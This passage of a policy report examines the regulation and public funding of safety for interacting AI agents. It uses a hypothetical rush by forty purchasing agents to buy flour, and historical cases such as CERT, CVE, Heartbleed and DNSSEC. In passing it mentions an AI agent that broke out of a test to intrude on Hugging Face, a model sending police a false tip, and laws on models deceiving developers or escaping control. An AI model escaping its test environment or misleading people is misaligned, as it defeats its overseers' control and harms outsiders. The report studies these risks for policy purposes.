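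Current AI laws borrow from several of these approaches, but most of their duties fall on model developers. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations meets this definition. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

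A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. A developer that follows it therefore has to consider how its model might interact with other AI systems, but doesn't have to test it with other developers' models.

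California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model takes one of a few listed actions, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts as a critical incident if it causes any death or injury. Otherwise, an incident generally counts only if it does damage on the scale of a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The Hugging Face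 intrusion might not have counted, because nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report.

| Law | What brings a firm under it | Does it reach interactions between different firms' agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Making a model above a size threshold | Only as a source of risk that one developer considers |
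| California's SB 53 | Making a very large model, with most duties for high-revenue firms | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Not directly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a connected product | Only through security flaws in that product |

The forty firms whose agents bought up the flour didn't make models or sell software, so none of these rules would apply to them. The EU AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not ordering flour. Competition and consumer law apply to everyone, but neither forbids buying too much after a bad stock report.

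The omission is unsurprising, since a legislator can identify the maker of a large model much more easily than the cause of a rush. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty with three settings. In the first, a single organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share a platform and its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and nobody is in charge. The further an agent operates from its owner's systems, the less the owner can do alone and the more safety depends on shared rules and infrastructure. Duties on a model's developer fit the first setting best. The marketplace in the flour example belongs to the second, where the platform could enforce a rule if the law gave it a reason to.

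### Should agents carry identification?

Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces of that infrastructure. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also calls for ways to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. The EU AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require an agent to disclose whose it is when it interacts with another agent.

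Since 2018, EU law has required trading firms to mark each order that an algorithm generates and to identify the algorithm. Firms must also test their algorithms, and exchanges must provide a place to do it. The marking works because every order passes through an exchange that can reject it. It helps regulators reconstruct what happened, but doesn't stop a crash. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order worth $444 billion, and the bank's systems sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. European share prices briefly plunged. British regulators later fined the bank nearly £62 million, which they could do because one firm was responsible.

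Identifying AI agents would help most with losses to outsiders that can be traced. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had carried a label naming Anthropic and a contact, the Philadelphia police could have asked the company about the false tip in July. Labels would have helped Hugging Face less, because an agent that has broken out of a test has no reason to identify itself. Websites would also have to turn away agents without a valid label, and many would hesitate while most legitimate agents had none. A mandate could solve this problem by making everyone start at once, as it does with number plates for drivers.

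A label wouldn't prevent a system-wide loss, since all forty purchasing agents could have been correctly labelled and the loss would still have happened. But if the label showed which model each agent ran on, a marketplace could see that thirty of the forty used the same one and limit their combined orders. That would be a crude version of the score regulators give to banks. However, a permanent label on a person's shopping agent would reduce their privacy by letting every shop track them. Number plates are again a reasonable guide, since any passer-by can read one but normally only the authorities can look up the owner.

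Identification also seems one of the more practical of the possible measures for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues include both traceable identity and "multi-agent stability" in their ten principles for managing agents, but say that practice around multi-agent systems still needs research. Nobody knows how to certify stability, so a law can't sensibly require it yet, but it can require identifying labels fairly soon.

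### Shared reports of AI incidents

The Singapore Consensus also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents in which AI played a part. The older cases suggest how to design this. Kesari's results favour sending reports to experts and, on weaker evidence, leaving out trivial ones. The TWA crash shows the value of telling competitors about near misses. Aviation also separates collecting reports of people's own mistakes from punishing them. California partly does this, since its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general enforces the law. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and supervises the developers that send them.

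From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the firms. The summaries will be useful for failures involving one developer, but a report from one firm is much less likely to reveal a failure between agents, because the firm may not know that anything went wrong. Each of the forty buyers of flour would have seen only its own large order, delivered or refused. The shortage would have been apparent at the bakery, but bakeries don't report to anyone under these laws.

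Somebody would therefore have to start from the harm and work backwards, as air accident investigators do. An investigator would need the right to collect records from the marketplace, the supplier and all forty buyers. To ensure those records exist, the law would first have to require the equivalent of a flight recorder, perhaps a log of each agent's orders and the information behind them, kept for a few months in a common format. Firms would object to the cost, the exposure of trade secrets and the risk that the logs would help people sue them. Keeping the investigator's conclusions out of court, as American law does for air accidents, would partly answer the last objection.

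An investigator that works for no single firm also needs a budget. Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board from general revenue, at roughly $140 million a year. An airline would have had little reason to pay for inquiries whose lessons go to all its competitors.

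## Has public money paid for protection that markets left out?

Like accident inquiries, other research can help the competitors of whoever pays for it. Economists have tried to measure how much of the benefit from one firm's research goes to other firms.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects of a firm's research on other firms. Those that work on similar technology can learn from it, while those that sell similar products may lose customers. The economists used the kinds of patents firms held to measure how similar their technologies were, and the industries they sold in to measure how directly they competed. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research to help determine whether the research caused these effects. They found that research by American firms was worth at least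 twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015, and found a wider gap:

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

The first number in each line is the median firm's yearly sales divided by its accumulated research spending. If a firm's accumulated research grows by 1 percent, its output rises by 0.015 percent because it becomes more productive, and by another 0.043 percent because it takes business from rivals. Other firms' output rises by 0.231 percent because they learn from the research. Society doesn't gain when a customer moves from one firm to another, so the 0.043, about three-quarters of the private return, appears only in the first line. Firms therefore have a much stronger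 reason to do research that wins customers than research that helps everybody, and studying how thousands of agents behave together wins very few customers.

These returns come from a simple calculation that treats all firms as alike, and from a sample of listed American companies with patents. They also measure output, and a study that prevented a flash crash might add little to anyone's sales, so the return on safety research could be far above or below 57.7 percent. The estimates support public help for research in general, but they don't show that officials would choose good projects, or that safety research deserves money more than malaria does. Evidence on those points must come from cases where someone paid for protection that everyone could use. The questions that helped in judging liability, about comparison, kind of loss, cost and missing conditions, apply to these cases too.

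### The Morris worm and the first response centre

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It reinfected computers that already had it, until many were running too many copies to do anything else. A widely repeated estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon worked out how to stop the worm, but many sites had disconnected themselves for safety and couldn't receive the instructions by email. Nobody was in charge of telling them. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a centre, which became known as CERT, to take reports of attacks and flaws, pass them to software makers and warn the public.

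The damage from the Morris worm was traced to Robert Morris, whom a court convicted in 1990. His fine was only $10,050, while official estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Liability would have done little for the victims. The market had also supplied plenty of experts but nobody to coordinate them.

No one can say how much damage CERT has prevented, because there is no similar internet without a response centre to compare it with. Other countries and many companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of them formed an association that now has hundreds of members. The fact that companies would pay for their own teams suggests that the work is useful, and that public money was needed mainly to start the first team and to maintain one that served everybody.

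### The list that everyone uses and one government pays for

Since 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Before that, a firm's scanner and the software's maker could use different names for the same flaw, which could make it hard for the firm to find the fix. The numbers are useful because everybody uses the same ones, and charging for them would drive some users away.

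On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that government funding for its CVE program would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. That is a small sum for a service that security teams all over the world depend on, and The Record reports that several countries had recently passed laws that rely on it.

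Funding for the CVE program now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that MITRE and CISA have renegotiated the contract. A member of the program's board understood that CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now has a protected place in it. But the contract is secret, and MITRE has refused to show it even to a board member who asked repeatedly, so outsiders can't check how long the money will last or what CISA expects in return.

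The program's workload is also growing quickly. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the program had published records of more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-September, partly because AI has made flaws easier to find. One expert Starks interviewed complained that a growing share of the records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Such records are of little use to a company that wants to check ten thousand programs automatically. Another expert said the program could already publish many measures of its quality but doesn't.

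In Varian's account of free riding, the party with the most to gain pays and the rest benefit. The United States has been that party for CVE for a quarter of a century. The arrangement worked well until a paperwork problem at one agency nearly stopped the service for everyone. According to The Record, several board members set up a CVE Foundation, which wants a non-profit with several public and private funders to take over. The European Union launched its own database in May 2025. More funders would make a sudden stop less likely, but each would have some reason to let the others pay, and rival lists could bring back the confusion that CVE ended.

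Congress may use the 2027 defence bill to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability program into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plan in June. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the program less able to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

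### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web. In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in it, which its finders named Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a very short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and get back that much of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw affected about 17 percent of secure web servers and had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years.

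The foundation behind OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, but always less than $1 million a year, and only one person worked on the software full-time. Within weeks, about a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

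The money helped. James Walden, a computer scientist who studied the project before and after, found that by the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code and had fixed 91 further flaws. (Walden warns against judging software by its number of known flaws, because a neglected project may have few only because nobody has looked.)

Free riding doesn't fully explain the earlier neglect. Any of those companies could easily have paid OpenSSL's whole budget, and would probably have gained by it. Olson expected one large member to pay for everybody in that situation. It seems more likely that the companies' managers didn't know how few people maintained the software. Google was already paying for part of the search for flaws, since one of its engineers was among those who found Heartbleed.

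*Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure* (Gates, Tridgell and colleagues), a study of whether the EU should set up its own fund, makes a similar point about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Organisations contribute about $1.7 billion a year to it, mostly as employees' time. But companies direct this help to projects they recognise as critical to their business, so a small library that thousands of companies use indirectly may get no support.

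sarahbmyers argues that the money after Heartbleed came only because of the crisis and was never enough to last. The record bears this out. The fund rescued OpenSSL, but in December 2021 a severe flaw turned up in Log4j, another free component inside a vast number of programs, which volunteers maintained in their spare time.

### Germany pays the maintainers

Germany opened its Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022 to look after software of this kind before it fails. In its first 12 months, the fund put €15.25 million from the economics ministry into 40 projects. By the time it became part of a permanent Sovereign Tech Agency, it had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. The agency's budget for 2025 was about €20 million.

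The agency mostly hires developers instead of giving grants. Developers anywhere in the world can agree on a piece of work, do it and send an invoice. For example, the agency paid a company €688,800 to improve Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows computers. It also pays contractors to help projects prevent and repair flaws. One contractor's report on its own work, Neighbourhoodie Software's *2.5 Years of STA Bug Resilience*, lists major updates to Log4j and much wider automated testing of systemd, a basic part of most Linux systems. In early 2026, the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Call for Tenders* invited bids to continue these services for up to four years.

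All this is evidence that the agency buys useful work at modest prices, but it doesn't show whether break-ins have fallen. Nobody seems to have compared the software it funded with similar software it turned down. That comparison looks feasible, because the fund had received nearly 500 applications totalling more than €114 million and could pay for only a small part of them. Researchers could follow the projects just above and just below the funding cut-off and measure how long each took to repair reported flaws.

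Gates and colleagues see the fund's time limits as its main weakness. Projects last 6 to 24 months, but software needs maintenance for as long as people use it. They propose an EU fund of at least €350 million over seven years. They calculated that figure by scaling Germany's spending up to the EU's population, not by estimating how much money the software needs. GitHub, a software platform that would benefit from such a fund, helped pay for their study. The EU fund was still a proposal in May 2026, when OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) called for it.

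### A discount that worked and clean-up centres that didn't

Subsidies can also pay firms to adopt a precaution that already exists. When somebody types a web address, the domain name system looks up the matching computer. An attacker who forges the answer can send a bank's customers to a fake site. The DNSSEC standard adds a digital signature to the answer, which makes forgeries detectable. The owner of the name has to arrange the signature, but it benefits only those visitors whose internet provider checks signatures. Providers had little reason to check while few names were signed, which in turn left owners with little reason to sign.

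The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish domains, .nl and .se, gave a discount for every signed name. In the Netherlands it was about 30 cents a year, too little to matter to a bakery with one website. But a company that manages a million names would save about €300,000 a year, and it can sign all of them with the same software. By 2017 roughly half of the names in each domain were signed, compared with about 1 percent in .com.

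The two registries also gave companies technical help, so the discount may not account for all of the adoption. The registries were paying for signatures, and the quality of those signatures was disappointing. Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found in 2018 that many large operators did the minimum needed to earn the discount, for instance by using short encryption keys and rarely replacing them.

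(No taxpayer's money was involved. The registries are non-profit bodies that live on fees, so owners of unsigned names were in effect paying those who signed.)

Several governments, including Germany's and Japan's, supported centres that helped people clean infected home computers. In 2015, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten tested the centres' effect with data on Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of machines from late 2008. Defenders had taken over the internet addresses the worm contacted for instructions, so they could count the infected machines in each country for years afterwards.

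Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years. The researchers found that the national centres had made no visible difference to how fast infections fell. A country's level of technical development and its use of pirated software explained much more. Conficker's makers had abandoned it, so internet providers may have focused on more active threats, and the centres may have done better against those.

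A later experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the missing element was a way to make customers act. Çetin, van Eeten and colleagues worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, the program behind the 2016 attack on Dyn. The provider emailed some customers, cut others off from most of the internet until they had dealt with the problem, and told a third group nothing. Within two weeks, 92 percent of the customers it had cut off were free of the infection. The emails had no detectable effect. Most of the customers who were told nothing also recovered, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai, so without that comparison the emails would have appeared to work.

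| | DNSSEC discount | Clean-up centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | A few hundred companies | Millions of computer owners |
| What they gained by acting | A payment for each name | Little, since the harm fell mostly on others |
| How the payer could check | Automatically | With difficulty |
| Result | About half of names signed | No visible effect on Conficker |

An AI subsidy on the Dutch pattern would pay the few companies that can change millions of agents at once. For example, a marketplace could charge lower fees for agents that prove who owns them, and a government could cover the difference at first. But a subsidy needs a known precaution to reward, and none exists yet against a rush to buy flour, so public money for that problem has to go to research first.

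### Counting asteroids

Asteroid surveys are an unusually pure public good. An impact would be nobody's fault, no company could charge for a warning, and everyone benefits from the search. The B612 Foundation, a charity founded by astronauts and scientists, tried to raise about $450 million for a private space telescope to search for asteroids, but gave up after several years.

In 1998 NASA agreed to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011, and for most of that time it spent only about $4 million a year. In 2005 Congress asked it to find 90 percent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed that target and has still found less than half. Because the target was so clear, the shortfall was easy to measure, and supporters of a dedicated space telescope used it to argue for one.

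Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they haven't found by checking how often a new search finds ones already known. If a telescope detects 200 large asteroids and 180 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 90 percent complete. Astronomers also correct for asteroids that are hard for any telescope to see. None of the large asteroids the surveys found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so most of what the public got for its money was good reason to worry less.

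Research on interacting agents has no target like this, partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as one failure. Companies also replace their models every few months and would train their agents to pass any published test, whereas asteroids stay much the same for millions of years and aren't affected by being counted.

Part of the method might still apply to AI agents. Suppose two teams search the same simulated market for ways to make agents fail. One finds 20 and the other finds 25, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures, which suggests that it found about half of all the failures, so the total is about 50. Together the teams found 35, so about 15 remain. This estimate would be too low if both teams looked in the same easy places, and it would apply only to that market and those models. But a funder could use it to set a target, such as finding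 80 percent of the failures in a standard market before the models in it go out of use. The funder could also keep some of the test conditions secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

### How public funding goes wrong

CERT was set up after a worm, and the Core Infrastructure Initiative was set up after Heartbleed. The European Commission also set aside €1 million in 2014, after Heartbleed, to check free software. Money provided after a crisis tends to go to whatever has just failed, and sudden disasters with a name are more likely to attract it. If thousands of AI purchasing agents make food a little more expensive every winter, there may never be a moment when legislators feel they have to act.

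Public money can also replace private money. The economist Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that firms in an American grant program for small businesses cut their own research spending by about as much as they received. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen later found the opposite across rich countries, where a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led firms to spend about 5 or 6 percent more of their own. The results may differ because of what the money bought. A firm that gets a grant for a project it had already planned can keep the money it would have spent, while research that opens up a new field gives firms something to build on. The same question applies to Germany's agency. Ordinary users never see much of what it funds, but it has also supported desktop systems, including more than €1 million for KDE (Nestor, 2026, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software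 Development*). Popular software of that kind might find other backers more easily than a library that users never see.

For AI, dependence on companies is probably the greater danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own research staff, tests new models before release because developers let it. A developer that disliked the results could stop giving it access. Research on agents from many firms needs all of those firms to cooperate. Public funders could set conditions, such as letting a company join a subsidised test environment only if it shares its agents' records with all the researchers there.

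A public body can come to serve the industry it is supposed to watch, which is known as capture, even without corruption. Companies know most about the subject, employ many of its experts and sometimes contribute to the budget. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that the UK institute launched in 2025. Their support gives the fund more money, but it would be awkward for such a fund to pay for a study showing that its backers' agents cause shortages.

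Politicians can redirect the work too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission closer to what industry wanted. A researcher who had planned a five-year project around the old mission would have had to start again.

### Public programmes for AI agents

Current programmes differ in who chooses the work and in what they pay for.

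| Programme | Who chooses | What it pays for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute grants | The institute, with expert reviewers | Outside research, including a 2024 scheme on "systemic" safety with up to £200,000 per project | Depends on companies for access to models |
| ARIA | A programme director with a budget and a thesis to test | Universities, companies and start-ups that fit the thesis | One person's mistake can shape a whole programme |
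| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff, with advice from industry | Guidelines and standards, including work on agents' security and identity that began in early 2026 | Firms may ignore the results |
| June 2026 call | Several public and private funders | Research on agents with different owners | Short grants |

The British institute's 2024 scheme used "systemic" broadly, to include deepfakes and failures in particular industries, so only part of it concerned interacting agents. ARIA's design suits a subject with no agreed method, because a director can back several unlikely approaches and drop those that fail. But Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn why a director chose one project over another.

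The American standards work most resembles the DNSSEC case. Agent identification, like signed domain names, needs wide adoption. A government body can bring rivals together to write a standard without much risk under competition law. The Dutch experience suggests that publishing a standard isn't enough, and that a small payment to the right companies may do more than a long campaign to persuade everybody.

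The June call shares a problem with the German fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the later years, although it can make exceptions where a university must have all the money before it hires. This lets the funder stop a failing project, but it is a poor way to maintain a shared test environment, which would need new agents every few months for as long as it was in use.

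### Could the industry pay?

A levy would make every firm in an industry contribute to research, so no firm could free ride. Australian grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of their crops towards research on better varieties and farming methods, and the government also contributes.

Britain's gambling levy is a closer precedent, because it pays for research on the harm that the industry does. Gambling companies used to decide how much to give, and some gave token amounts. Since April 2025 the law has required them to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected this to raise about £100 million a year and assigned a fifth of it to research. A public research agency manages the research money, and the companies have no say in which studies it funds. The levy is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced harm.

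An AI levy could be tiny. If developers' total revenue were $100 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.01 percent would raise $10 million a year, as much as the whole June call. Like the tax behind the American oil spill fund, a levy on revenue wouldn't make any firm more careful. It would only pay for knowledge, and perhaps for an investigator. It also wouldn't charge people who run open models at home, or firms that use agents without selling them, such as the forty that bought up the flour. Charging only developers would still be sensible, because there are few of them and they would pass some of the cost on to their customers.

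Grain growers support their levy because the research raises their own harvests. AI developers, like the gambling companies, would be paying for studies that might lead to limits on what they sell. Some would probably contribute voluntarily, as Google DeepMind did in June, but an industry vote would be a poor way to set the levy rate.
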